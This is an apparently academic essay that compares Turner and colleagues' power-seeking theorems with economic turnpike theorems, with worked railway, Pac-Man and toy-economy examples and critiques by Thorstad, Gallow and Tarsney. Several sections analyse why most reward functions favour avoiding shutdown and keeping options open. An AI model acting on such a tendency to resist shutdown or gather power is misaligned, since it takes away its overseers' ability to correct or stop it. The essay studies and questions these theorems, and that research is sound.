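As γ approaches 1, a single day on the way matters less and less. Turner and colleagues therefore also consider agents who care only about their average reward in the long run. For such an agent, what matters about a policy is its *recurrent state distribution*, the share of time the agent spends in each state over an infinite future. This is the limit of (1 − γ)f as γ approaches 1. In the original railway, four of these distributions matter, one for settling in the village and one for settling in each of the three towns. The extra day at the junction no longer counts, so the comparison needs no halt.

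Theorem 6.13 concerns two sets of recurrent state distributions, D and D′, that the agent can bring about from the same state. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that the distributions in D and D′ share no states with any non-dominated recurrent state distribution outside the two sets. Then, for most reward distributions, a policy that ends up in D is at least as likely to be average-optimal as one that ends up in D′. The separation condition again prevents the swap from benefiting an option outside D and D′.

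The theorem adds that if D also contains a non-dominated member beyond the copy, the reverse statement fails, so in at least one orbit strictly more goals favour the larger set than the smaller one. Christian Tarsney gives an example involving lotteries in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. One action leads to a lottery that gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Another lets the agent choose between two lotteries, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. Exchanging outcomes 1 and 2 turns the single lottery into one of the pair, so the pair is strictly the larger set. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the single lottery, and every agent with the opposite preference takes the pair, so equal numbers of goals favour each action. If each outcome is a permanent state, this example appears to meet the theorem's condition for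 a strict majority. This part of the theorem therefore seems to need a further assumption when actions lead to lotteries.

Corollary 6.14 bears on shutdown. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in at least two states, and let x be one of them. For most reward distributions, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be average-optimal as ending up in x. The reverse does not hold if there are three or more such states.

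The corollary concerns the states where an agent stays for ever. It predicts that most goals will not make a robot idle for ever at one exact spot in the middle of a room, though the robot may still cross that spot on the way to something else. An agent cannot leave a terminal state, however, so entering one means staying there. If a model represents shutdown as a terminal state and includes other states where the agent could stay, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost is just to the left, going left leads only to the "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possible endings reachable.

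These results describe where average-optimal policies end up, but not the route they take. In some environments, a step towards more POWER is a detour for most goals. The results also do not cover optimal actions at discount factors just below 1, which the paper leaves to later work. The paper's statement that such agents tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment" is a conjecture. Tarsney points out that power in this sense need not be scarce. For example, if friends are ordering a pizza together and each would accept any suggestion, all of them have complete power over the toppings.

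### How large the majority is

A single swap proves only that the smaller set gets no more than half of the votes. On the original railway, a patient traveller prefers the junction for three-quarters of reward functions. Turner's 2020 draft had an exact formula for cases like this. Draw every state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution, and suppose that every policy eventually settles in a single state. If C is the set of states where the agent can settle and C₁ is some part of it, then in the limit of γ = 1 the share of reward functions that send the agent to C₁ is

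|C₁| / |C|

Each state in C is equally likely to have the highest reward, and ties have probability zero. One of the draft's examples is a textbook grid world with eleven states, and the agent can stay in any of them forever. For any given state, 10/11 of reward functions make a sufficiently farsighted agent settle in a different one.

The orbit method gives up independence and identical draws, and at first it gave up the ratio too. In 2021 Turner and colleagues asked whether a million suitable swaps guarantee a stronger tendency than one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that they can. Their illustration reduces Pac-Man to three endings: the player dies at once, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Give these endings the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order:

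| Utility function | Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| u with death and cherry swapped | 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| u with death and apple swapped | 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| u′ | 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| u′ with death and cherry swapped | 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| u′ with death and apple swapped | 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

Two of the six versions make death the best ending. Each of these is matched with two versions that make survival better, and those four are all different, so twice as many versions favour survival as favour death.

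In the general theorem, A is the smaller set of outcomes and B the larger. Suppose there are n permutations, each of which turns every version that favours A into one that favours B. Suppose also that two different permutations never produce the same result, even from different starting versions. Each permutation then turns the versions that favour A into a separate, equally large set of versions that favour B, so at least n times as many versions favour B as favour A. On the original railway, the village can swap rewards with each of the three towns. For an agent who cares only about the long run, this gives a ratio of at least three to one, which agrees with the 2020 formula.

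### Agents that do not optimise

The same count works for agents that don't choose the best outcome. Turner and Tadepalli replace the reward function with any parameter θ that influences a decision, and the optimal choice with any rule that turns θ into probabilities of outcomes. They call the rule *retargetable* from A to B if some permutation of θ turns every case where A is more likely than B into one where B is more likely. Retargetability alone is enough to prove the majority result, and n suitable permutations give the ratio of n to one.

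An agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility is retargetable for the same reason as one that always picks the highest. A rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1 is also retargetable. A rule that always chooses death is not, because rearranging its input has no effect.

The conclusion depends on what the parameter θ describes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Suppose the player has five possible first moves, and all are fatal except climbing down a ladder. If θ assigns a reward to each first move and the agent takes the move with the highest reward, versions of θ that favour another move outnumber those that favour climbing down by at least four to one, so most versions kill the player. If θ instead assigns rewards to what the player sees a thousand steps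 later, most versions make the agent climb down, because survival leads to far more possible outcomes. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so we need to know how the agent makes decisions to tell which case applies.

Whether a training method can be retargeted also depends on how well it learns. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room of the temple, so changing its rewards cannot retarget it to outcomes elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably can be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli infer from examples like these that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, though they describe this as speculation. The inference is plausible because a method that works for many tasks must respond to changes in the task.

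### Does the count say anything about real goals?

The theorem counts reward functions, but this does not establish how probable each one is. In a footnote to their definition of "most", Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the definition gives each orbit the *counting measure*, which weights every version equally. People might be more likely to specify some versions than others. In their discussion section, they say that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking where the theorems apply, but that designers usually try to specify a good one. They reply that good versions may be hard to specify. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering, and the theorem does not support it.

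Thorstad calls this weakness *designer neutrality*. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, but the theorem describes what would happen if they used no judgement, so at most it shows that some judgement is necessary.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad takes the objection further. Suppose an agent in a small maze values being shut down at 3 and anything else at 2 or less. It will shut itself down, and the fact that most rearrangements of its values would make it do otherwise does not affect its behaviour. To predict behaviour from the number of such rearrangements, we have to add that the agent could easily have had one of the rearranged sets of values. Thorstad denies that this follows for an agent with a reasonable capacity to learn values and reasonable training.

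His analogy is a man who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 ways to assign these four values to the outcomes, a crime is the best option. Adding more crimes would raise that share but would hardly make the man more dangerous. The analogy shows that the number of bad options does not indicate how likely bad values are. It is less reassuring about machines, because it assumes a man whose upbringing has already given him good values, and the wider dispute is about whether training will work as well on an AI system.

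Thorstad's other argument changes how the model divides the world into states. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders can accept this, in which case designers have an easy way to keep agents harmless. Or they can answer that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike. But then counting every permutation of rewards is no longer legitimate, and the same doubt applies to the many states that an agent can reach by avoiding shutdown.

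The natural fix is to permit only some reward functions, such as those that depend on features an agent might plausibly care about. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem allows this, since it requires only that the permutations it uses keep reward functions within the permitted set. In one of their Montezuma examples, the reward depends only on the values of a key, a sword, a torch and an amulet, so one permutes those four values instead of the rewards of a huge number of screens. Dreamland then loses its advantage if all its states have the same features. Someone still has to justify the choice of features on grounds outside the mathematics.

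### What random goals would and would not imply

Other critics grant, for the sake of argument, that goals are random, and ask how much follows. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Every possible world has the same expected value for her, the draws are symmetric around that value, and how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes another. Gallow proves that, for any two plans, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one.

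This is compatible with the power-seeking theorems, because they compare groups of plans. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia is offered a series of prizes, one a day, and each day can take that day's prize or wait for the next. Suppose there are five prizes and their values are all drawn from the same distribution. Today's prize then has an even chance of beating any one of the others, but it is the best of the five only one time in five. Sia therefore waits four times out of five, as the formula in Turner's 2020 draft implies.

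Gallow accepts that randomly drawn desires favour choices that lead to more choices later, but denies that this amounts to a drive to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game and leaves her alive, or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more later choices, so random desires make her more likely to play. Proposition 6.9 does not apply here because certain survival has no copy among lotteries that include some chance of death, so roulette does not offer the larger set in the sense the proof requires.

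Random desires also create a bias against leaving things to chance, and the two biases can conflict. An early action that opens up many later choices may also make the future harder to predict. In a reply to readers of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision. He also asked those who disliked his way of drawing desires which distribution they would use instead.

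Tarsney gives a partial defence of the thesis under weaker assumptions than Gallow's. Permuting the outcomes must leave the probability of a utility function unchanged, every region of possible utility functions must have positive probability, and complete indifference must have zero probability. The utilities of different outcomes need not be drawn independently. If one situation offers a copy of another's lotteries, possibly along with more, an agent whose utility function is drawn this way is at least as likely to choose the first situation as the second. If the copy lies strictly inside the larger set, with room in every direction, the agent is strictly more likely to choose the first.

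Many pairs of situations, however, have no ranking of this kind. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One action lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets the agent make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent who values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the bad one, and only 11/12 by boosting a good one. An agent who values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/4 by boosting it, and only 1/9 by ruling out another. In the terms of Turner and colleagues, every utility function in the first agent's orbit favours ruling out an outcome, and every one in the second agent's orbit favours boosting one. Neither action is therefore better for "most" goals, and permuting outcomes cannot settle which one gives the agent more power.

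Tarsney explicitly declines to argue that the goals of real AI systems will be random, or nearly random. He remarks that an even chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, so the exact size of the majority hardly matters. This is a fair point about how much risk is acceptable, but an even chance is a reasonable estimate only if random goals are a reasonable model of what training produces, which Thorstad disputes.

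### Trained agents

One reply is to count only goals that training could have produced. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) call a goal *training-compatible* if it is consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and they assume that the agent learns one of these goals. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutdown, and prove under simplifying assumptions that it will probably avoid shutdown.

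Such an argument can still use permutations, because swapping the values of states absent from training leaves the training rewards unchanged. It answers part of Thorstad's objection, since designers' choices now affect which goals count. But it still depends on an assumption about how an agent comes to value unfamiliar states. If training teaches general concepts, such as harm to people, that carry over to new situations, some training-compatible goals may be much more likely than others.

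By 2022 Turner had also become more cautious about treating a reward function as a description of what a trained agent wants. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote to their paper that rewards modify a neural network during training, but do not ensure that it will pursue reward in situations unlike those it trained on. A theorem about optimal policies for a reward function therefore does not directly describe a network trained with that function. Turner and Tadepalli also list cases where their results are not worrying or do not apply. An AI system may share human interests, its decisions may not be retargetable, or they may be retargetable only over immediate actions rather than final outcomes.

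Turner and Tadepalli suggest a less direct connection that does not rely on optimality. Different reward settings might train different internal goals into an agent, much as changes to a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. Training would then be retargetable through its reward settings, and for most settings a sufficiently capable agent would seek power. They present this as speculation too. Even if it is correct, "most" refers to the reward settings that designers could choose, and designers do not choose them at random.

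## What happens when both theorems are applied to the same small economy?

We built the economy below for this report and kept it small enough to check both theorems by hand. It starts with one unit of capital. In each period, the planner either doubles each unit of capital or turns it into one unit of product A or product B. Products last forever, but they cannot be turned back into capital or used to make anything else. In the last period, the planner must turn all remaining capital into products.

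Her plan lasts four periods (T = 4), so capital can double at most three times, and she can end with at most eight units of product. If she converts a unit of capital in the first period, she ends with one unit of product from it instead of eight. A unit she converts in the second period yields one instead of four, and a unit she converts in the third yields one instead of two.

### Divisible goods and a target ratio

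Suppose first that goods are divisible and that the planner wants as much as possible of A and B in some fixed ratio. If she wants three units of A for each unit of B, she should let all her capital double for three periods and then make six units of A and two of B. If she wants only B, she should do the same for three periods and then make eight units of B. The first three periods are the same for every ratio, because converting capital early reduces the final total and she can still set the ratio in the last period.

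Since we already know the best plans, we can see how tight the general turnpike bound is. The turnpike here is a stock of capital alone, which doubles each period (α = 2). Prices of 1 for capital, A and B satisfy von Neumann's conditions. At those prices, doubling turns one unit of value into two, while converting capital or storing a product leaves value unchanged. Value is *diverted* if it goes into conversion or storage. If the planner diverts everything in a period, the growth factor is half the maximum, so δ = 1/2.

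The comparison path needs one change. In the general proof, the planner stays on the turnpike to the end, and we count the target bundles in her final stock. In this economy that stock would contain no A or B, so the count would be zero and the bound would be infinite. The comparison path must therefore leave the turnpike for a final conversion step. It doubles capital for T − 1 periods and then converts everything in the target ratio, which yields 2^(T−1) units. The best plan must end with at least as much value, so if it has τ exceptional periods,

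2^(T−1) ≤ value of the final stock ≤ δ^τ 2^T

This leaves δ^τ ≥ 1/2, whatever the horizon and the target.

With δ = 1/2, the bound allows one fully diverted period, and the best plan has exactly one, the last. The bound is much looser if we also count periods in which the planner diverts as little as a tenth of the value. One unit of value then grows to 1.9 instead of 2, so δ is 0.95 and τ is at most ln 2 / ln(1/0.95), or about 13.5. The bound therefore allows thirteen such periods, which rules out nothing in a four-period plan and is twelve more than the best plan has in a thousand periods.

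The looseness comes from treating every exceptional period as if it lost only 5 per cent, when the final conversion loses half. If we use the actual loss for the last period, it accounts for the whole factor of 2 between the two ends of the chain. The best plan then cannot lose anything in an earlier period, which is the exact answer.

### Whole units and arbitrary goals

Now suppose that capital and products come in whole units, and let a goal be any assignment of rewards to final bundles. One planner may most want three units of A, and another may most want one unit of A and six of B. This is the setting of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, in which an agent moves through a finite decision tree and may have any utilities for the outcomes at its ends. In an MDP, each final bundle would be a terminal state, and the agent would care only about which one it reached.

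If the planner converts first, she ends with one unit of A or one of B. If she doubles first, she has two units of capital, and each can become one, two, three or four units of product by the end. (To get three, she doubles the unit, then converts one of the resulting pair and doubles the other.) Her total can therefore be any number from two to eight. A total of n allows n + 1 different bundles, from no A to all A, so doubling first leads to

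3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 = 42

bundles. Together with the two that she can reach by converting first, this makes 44.

If the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each of the 44 bundles is equally likely to be her favourite, so doubling first is optimal for 42/44, or 21/22, of reward functions. Permuting the rewards gives the same ratio without assuming independence. The 42 bundles that begin with doubling contain 21 copies of the two that begin with conversion, so by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, at least 21 times as many permuted versions of any reward function favour doubling first as favour converting first.

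The majority does not hold for the rest of the turnpike path. Only the nine bundles with a total of eight require all capital to grow until the last period, so full growth is optimal for 9/44 of goals. Another 26 bundles, with totals from four to seven, allow full growth for the first two periods but require some conversion in the third.

Full growth is best for every target in the first version but only for about a fifth of goals in the second, because the second set of goals includes many for which a larger bundle is worse. Indivisibility does not explain the difference. A planner with whole units who always prefers more of either product will also grow everything to the end, because that lets her improve on any smaller bundle.

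### What a longer plan changes

Let N = 2^(T−1) be the largest possible total. The number of bundles with totals from 1 to N is N(N + 3)/2, and two of them begin with conversion. The share of goals that favour converting first is therefore

4 / (N(N + 3))

| Periods (T) | Largest total (N) | Final bundles | Goals that favour converting first | Goals that favour full growth to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
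| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 1/7 | 5/14 |
| 4 | 8 | 44 | 1/22 | 9/44 |

As the plan gets longer, more goals favour the first step along the turnpike, but fewer favour following it all the way. With ten periods there are 131,840 bundles. About 94 per cent of goals are compatible with full growth for the first seven periods and 75 per cent for the first eight, but only 0.4 per cent for all nine periods before the final conversion. Under most goals, the planner therefore stays on the turnpike for most of the plan, which combines the "most goals" of power-seeking theorems with the "most of the time" of turnpike theorems.

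This result is still not a turnpike theorem, because it does not hold for each goal separately. A planner who wants exactly three units of A must start converting in the second period and has nothing left to do after the third. If her plan lasts a thousand periods, she spends 999 of them wholly or partly off the turnpike. The majority grows only because planners like her become a smaller share of all possible planners.

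The guarantee from permuting rewards counts only whole copies of the smaller set, so it can understate the true share. In the economy with T = 2, two bundles begin with conversion and three with doubling. Only one whole copy fits, so the guarantee is one half, while the true share is 3/5. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* (Turner, 2021) gives an example with 2 options against 51. Twenty-five whole copies fit, which guarantees 25/26, and Turner conjectured that the exact ratio, 51/53, would hold. The conjecture is true when each option is a single final outcome, as in this economy, because permuting the rewards puts the highest reward on every outcome equally often.

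In 2023 Turner added a note calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" because it treats reward functions as goals.

### Free disposal and nested options

The planner has so far had to keep whatever she makes. Radner's planners could throw goods away. If she can too, she may also end with nothing, which brings the number of possible final bundles to 45. If she converts first, she can now end with one unit of A, one unit of B or nothing. She can reach all 45 bundles if she doubles first, because she can discard whatever she does not want.

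The larger set of options now contains the smaller set itself, whereas before it contained only a copy. The best option in a set is always at least as good as the best option in any of its subsets, so doubling first is weakly optimal for every goal. Proving this doesn't require swapping rewards or counting goals.

Tarsney calls the relation between options nested like this *inclusion*. He proves that an agent with a randomly generated utility function, who breaks ties at random, is strictly more likely to choose the larger set. If rewards in this economy are drawn independently, doubling first is strictly better for 42/45 of goals. Planners with the other 3/45 are indifferent, and if they toss a coin, 29/30 of all planners double first. Slightly fewer planners strictly prefer doubling than did without disposal, but now none strictly prefers converting.

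Because she can discard goods, a planner who wants three units of A can let all her capital grow until the last period, make eight units and discard five. The same growth plan is therefore optimal for every goal, as in the turnpike version, although other plans do equally well for 36 of the 45 bundles.

Tarsney thinks inclusion explains some of the standard examples of instrumental goals. An agent that survives could do nothing, so with some idealisation it can still bring about whatever would have followed from its destruction. An agent that receives free information can ignore it and act as it would have without it. He concedes that real choices rarely have this form, since most actions close off possibilities that others leave open.

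The example shows how easily the guarantee can fail. Suppose that doubling carries a tiny risk of destroying the capital. A planner who likes a single unit of A best would gain nothing from doubling, so she strictly prefers to convert first. Small disposal costs have the same effect. A planner who wants eight units of A, however, might accept a considerable risk to keep the extra options.

### How the division of outcomes changes the count

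If goals in the version without disposal distinguish only between "one unit" and "more than one", converting first leads to the former and doubling first to the latter. Independently drawn rewards then favour each action equally often. The share favouring doubling first falls from 21/22 to exactly half, even though the economy is the same.

Other coarse divisions of the outcomes give different results. If goals depend only on the total number of units, there are eight outcomes and 7/8 of goals favour doubling first. If goals depend only on whether the final stock is all A, all B or mixed, converting first can reach two of the three outcomes and doubling first can reach all three. The options are then nested even without disposal, so no goal favours converting first, but only a third strictly favour doubling first.

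Dividing the outcomes more finely can also change the share. In the same post, Turner observed that the share stays the same if the extra detail multiplies the options on both sides equally. For example, if the planner could wrap any final bundle in red or blue paper, there would be 4 bundles against 84, and the share would still be 21/22. But if each single unit came in red or blue, converting first would lead to 4 outcomes and doubling first to 490, because larger bundles allow more combinations of colours. A reader objected that we may know one part of the world in detail and another only roughly, so that the part we know well dominates the count. Turner agreed, and called the observation only the start of a theory.

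Describing some outcomes in more detail than others can reverse the result. If products made in the first period come in a hundred colours and later products in only one, converting first leads to 200 outcomes, and doubling first is optimal for only 42/242 of goals, or about 17 per cent. Dreamland, the network of harmless states that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* puts in place of a single shutdown state, works the same way.

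Turner's *MDPs are not subjective* answers the charge that such divisions are arbitrary. In one version of the charge, a student describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog's text counts as part of the state, each sequence of actions leads to a different state, and every state has the same POWER. Turner replies that an agent's encoding of its observations and actions, together with the dynamics of its task, determines the MDP. The claim that the "game over" screen in Pac-Man stands for an astronomical number of different states is a claim about that encoding, which we can check and find false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to let the player die at once.

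The reply determines how many outcomes an agent can tell apart, but the count also depends on whether its goals treat them as separate. A planner may be able to recognise all 44 bundles and still care only whether she has more than one unit. When rewards depend on only a few features, as in the Montezuma example, outcomes should be counted by those features, and that count can't be calculated from the agent's encoding alone.

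The turnpike version depends less on such choices because its proof does not count outcomes. If A and B each came in a hundred colours, planners could have targets for 200 products, and all of them would still let their capital grow until the last period. But the proof does not cover the planner who needs only a hundred oxen, or one who cares only about having more than one unit. The second planner can stop growing her capital after the first period.

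## Which steps of the two proofs correspond, and where does the match fail?

All but one of the steps in the turnpike proof have fairly close counterparts for an agent in an MDP. The exception is the step in which the value of the final stock limits what any planner can achieve. Because of this step, the turnpike theorem covers only planners who always have a use for more goods, which excludes a planner whose only goal is to have more than one unit of product. A power-seeking theorem includes her, but its claim is about most goals, so it can hold even if hers is an exception.

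### Every goal or most goals

| | Turnpike theorem | Power-seeking theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Every target in a restricted class | Most reward functions in a class closed under permutation |
| Behaviour | Most periods of the plan | One choice, or the final destination |
| What the proof counts | Periods | Reward functions |

Both conclusions are statements about the sizes of sets. Faulwasser and Grüne call a result like Radner's a "cardinality" turnpike, because it limits the number of exceptional periods. Turner and colleagues define "most" by a "cardinality inequality" between two sets of reward functions. The turnpike theorem has the form

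for every target and every T: number of periods at least ε from the turnpike ≤ k

and the power-seeking theorem has the form

for every reward function R: number of versions of R that favour a ≥ number that favour a′

The limit k applies to each planner separately, so the exceptions of two planners add up. Majorities are harder to combine. Turner and colleagues point out that most distributions may give state A less POWER than state B, and most may give B less than C, but the two majorities need not consist of the same distributions. The same problem arises with successive choices. Suppose an agent faces three choices in a row, and two-thirds of goals favour keeping options open at each. Every goal might favour it at exactly two of the three, so that no goal favours it at all three. Separate power-seeking results for each step therefore do not together describe a path, whereas a turnpike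 theorem does.

The theorems also can't exchange their classes of goals. If we permute the rewards of final bundles, a planner who wants as much as possible may become one who likes a single unit best, and Radner's theorem doesn't cover her. Using only permutations that keep every planner within Radner's class, such as exchanging seed and oxen in everyone's preferences, doesn't help either. The power-seeking proof uses permutations to turn planners who oppose growth into planners who favor it, which shows that the majority favor it, but no planner in Radner's class opposes growth when the plan is long.

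### What a long horizon does

In Radner's theorem, the number of exceptional periods stays fixed as T grows. A longer plan only adds periods in the middle, where all planners do nearly the same thing, and does not improve the planner's behaviour in the exceptional periods.

Making an agent in an MDP more patient gives more weight to the time after the paths to different goals separate. On the railway, a traveller bound for the coast and one bound for the mountains both spend a day at the junction, then live in different towns for ever. As γ approaches 1, that shared day becomes negligible compared with the time that follows. In the turnpike theorems, a longer horizon instead lengthens the part of the plan that doesn't depend on the goal.

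Faulwasser and Grüne also define a turnpike for plans that never end, by replacing T with infinity. Because the number of exceptions is finite, all optimal paths must then converge to the same steady state. Each traveller instead converges to her own favourite place. Radner's problem has no infinite version, because his planners' goals concern only the last day.

The two main power-seeking results also differ in how patient the agent must be. Proposition 6.9, which compares actions, holds at every discount factor because its copy must match the original day by day. Its strict part covers only discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, so the proposition allows ties at γ = 0. For example, if the agent cares only about tomorrow and the rewards of all states are independent and identically distributed, two actions that lead to different states are equally likely to be best. Theorem 6.13, which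 compares final destinations, uses average reward, which ignores everything that happens on the way. Its copy therefore has to match only in the long run, which is a much easier condition to meet.

Time matters even less in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which uses decision trees. Its agents, like Radner's planners, care only about the final outcome, so a longer tree matters only if it changes which outcomes they can reach.

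### A quantity that cannot rise

Panek's version of the turnpike proof has four separate parts: a limit on how fast the value of the stock can grow, a strict loss away from the turnpike, a comparison path, and an upper bound on every planner's utility.

The first ingredient concerns the discounted value

p·y_t / α^t

which is the value of the stock after we remove the growth that the turnpike would have provided. It never rises along any feasible path. In Panek's model, this remains true even though planners can invest in better technology. He calculates α and p from a *limit technology*, which contains every technology that any investment plan could bring about, so the prices already allow for all possible improvements.

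For a deterministic MDP with finitely many states, POWER in the limit γ = 1 behaves the same way. An agent that follows a fixed policy must eventually repeat a *cycle* of states, which may be a single state where the agent stays. For each reward function, the best long-run average reward is therefore the highest average on any cycle the agent can reach.

Theorem 17 in a 2020 draft of the paper by Turner and colleagues states that if an agent can get from s to s′, then

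POWER(s, 1) ≥ POWER(s′, 1)

The proof starts with any reward function and the best cycle reachable from s′. The agent can also reach that cycle from s by going through s′. Its best average reward from s is therefore at least as high as from s′. Since this holds for each reward function, it also holds for the average over all of them.

With independent uniform rewards, the best of n draws averages n/(n + 1). The traveller starts at home with four places to settle, so her POWER is 4/5. It falls to 3/4 at the junction, where she has three places left, and to 1/2 on the coast, where she has one.

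When moves have random results, POWER can rise from one state to the next. Suppose the only train from home is equally likely to end up in the village or at the junction. Home then has a POWER of 5/8, halfway between 1/2 and 3/4, so a traveller's POWER rises if she reaches the junction. But the average POWER over an action's possible results cannot exceed the POWER of the state where the action is taken, because the best long-run average from that state already allows for taking the action and then doing as well as possible.

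Discounting also permits small rises. From s the agent can always step to s′, so

POWER(s, γ) ≥ γ POWER(s′, γ) + (1 − γ) × average reward of s′

A single step can therefore raise POWER by at most 1 − γ times the gap between POWER(s′, γ) and that average reward. With γ = 0.9, the POWER of a traveller who must wait a day before reaching the junction rises from 0.725 to 0.75 on arrival, which equals this bound. The bound shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

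### A strict loss

By the value-loss lemma, the quantity tracked in the turnpike proof falls by at least a fixed proportion in every period the path spends away from the turnpike. In Theorem 17, POWER also falls strictly when the agent moves to a state from which it can reach fewer of the previously available cycles, and otherwise stays the same.

An agent that can reach one state on a cycle can reach all of them, so an agent that loses a cycle loses every state on it. For some reward functions, those states were the best available. POWER therefore falls strictly, even if no agent would strictly prefer the lost cycle to settling in a single state.

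Radner needed a compactness argument to show that small departures from the turnpike could not cause arbitrarily small losses. A finite MDP has only finitely many steps, so the smallest loss of POWER is automatically positive, though it can still be tiny. With uniform rewards, losing one of four places to settle lowers POWER by 1/20, and losing one of a hundred lowers it by about 1/10,000.

The more important difference is how often the loss occurs. A planner who keeps the wrong mix of goods falls further behind in every period, whereas a traveller who settles in the village loses POWER only on the day she arrives, however long she stays.

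POWER at γ = 1 can fall only a limited number of times along a path, however long the path is. Two states belong to the same group if the agent can get from each to the other. POWER is the same throughout a group, and a path that leaves a group can never return to it, so if there are m groups, POWER falls at most m − 1 times. This result resembles Radner's, but it holds for all paths, including those of an agent that acts at random, so we can't infer anything from it about what is optimal.

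The strict dissipativity condition in *Dissipativity and optimal control* also requires the loss to recur in every period spent away from the steady state. POWER meets the weaker requirement that the quantity never rises, but it doesn't add a new loss for each period spent in a state with few options.

### A comparison path

Radner's comparison path, which joins the turnpike at once and stays there, sets a minimum that every planner's optimal path must reach.

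The swap in the power-seeking proof uses the same principle. If a traveller preferred the village, the trip to the coast is a comparison path for that traveller's counterpart, so the counterpart's best trip through the junction must be worth at least as much. Radner compares two paths under one goal, while the swap turns a path under one goal into a path under another.

We can also construct a comparison path like Radner's that keeps POWER as high as possible. If the traveller could stay at home for as long as she liked, she could wait there for a thousand days before going to her favourite place, and her long-run average reward would be as high as if she had gone at once. This plan achieves the best possible average for every goal, so it is a better comparison path than Radner's, which wastes some goods at each end.

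But it does not force the traveller to keep her options open. If the coast is her favourite, she can go straight there, give up everything else, and achieve the same average. To rule out such a path, we would need to show that losing POWER makes her worse off.

### A ceiling on every goal

In the turnpike proof, a path whose stock falls far enough behind in value does make every planner worse off. A planner's utility is at most a fixed multiple of the final stock's value, so her utility is then lower than the comparison path guarantees, and such a path cannot be optimal.

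The corresponding claim for an MDP would be that an agent's best long-run average from a state is at most some multiple of that state's POWER. With uniform rewards between 0 and 1, this is true but uninformative, because POWER is never below 1/2. Twice the POWER is therefore at least 1, and no agent can get more than 1. Subtracting the minimum, so that only the POWER above 1/2 counts, makes the claim false. The coast then scores zero, but a traveller who likes it best gets her highest possible reward there, so no multiple of the score is an upper bound on her average.

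No other formula would give a useful upper bound on the average reward agents can get from the coast if the same bound must hold for every permutation of a reward function. One permutation gives the coast the highest reward of all, so the bound must be at least that high. No agent can average more than the highest reward anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. The same is true of every state where an agent can stay, because some permutation makes that state an agent's favourite, and that agent can still get its highest possible average reward after losing every other option.

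Radner's planners are different because none of them prefers a low-value stock to one that contains more of every good. The ceiling can still fail for them, as it does when a planner wants only straw and straw has a price of zero.

Control theory needs no separate ceiling because it measures the loss in terms of the planner's own running cost. The *storage function* takes the place of the stock's value. Under a condition that Trélat and Zuazua call strong duality, it can be linear, like the value of a stock at fixed prices. But the proof generally needs a different inequality for each running cost, with a different steady state and different prices. Radner's planners can share one set of prices because they have no running cost and differ only in their targets.

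POWER uses an average over goals in place of the common ceiling. If POWER falls, agents do worse on average across goals, but an agent with a particular goal may lose nothing.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* introduces this average as an expectation under uncertainty about rewards, which suggests a case where a ceiling does hold. Suppose a traveller must choose her first train before she learns which places she will like. If she is patient and learns this on arrival, the POWER of the next state is exactly the average reward she can expect from it, so she should choose the train that leads to the most POWER. If she already knows her favourite place, she doesn't have this reason to seek POWER.

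### A detour for most goals

Losing POWER can hurt agents on average without hurting most of them. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the step towards more POWER is wrong for most goals. A new railway example has the same numbers. A traveller can go from home to a port or a hub. At the port, she can settle or take a train to the hub. She cannot stay at the hub, but she can take a train from there to either of two towns and settle.

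From the port she can settle in any of three places, and from the hub only two, so with uniform rewards and γ = 1, the port has a POWER of 3/4 and the hub 2/3. But each of the three places is equally likely to be her favourite, and if it is one of the towns, she should go directly to the hub, because going through the port would replace a day in her favourite town with a day in a place she likes less. As γ approaches 1, the port is the best first stop for a third of reward functions and the hub for two-thirds.

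Home also has a POWER of 3/4, so moving to the hub lowers POWER by 1/12 and moving to the port leaves it unchanged. Only travellers whose favourite place is the port lose anything by going to the hub. They make up a third of all travellers and would lose 1/4 on average, which gives the overall loss of 1/12. Turner and colleagues explain that POWER depends on the mean of the optimal values, while the chance that an action is optimal behaves more like a median.

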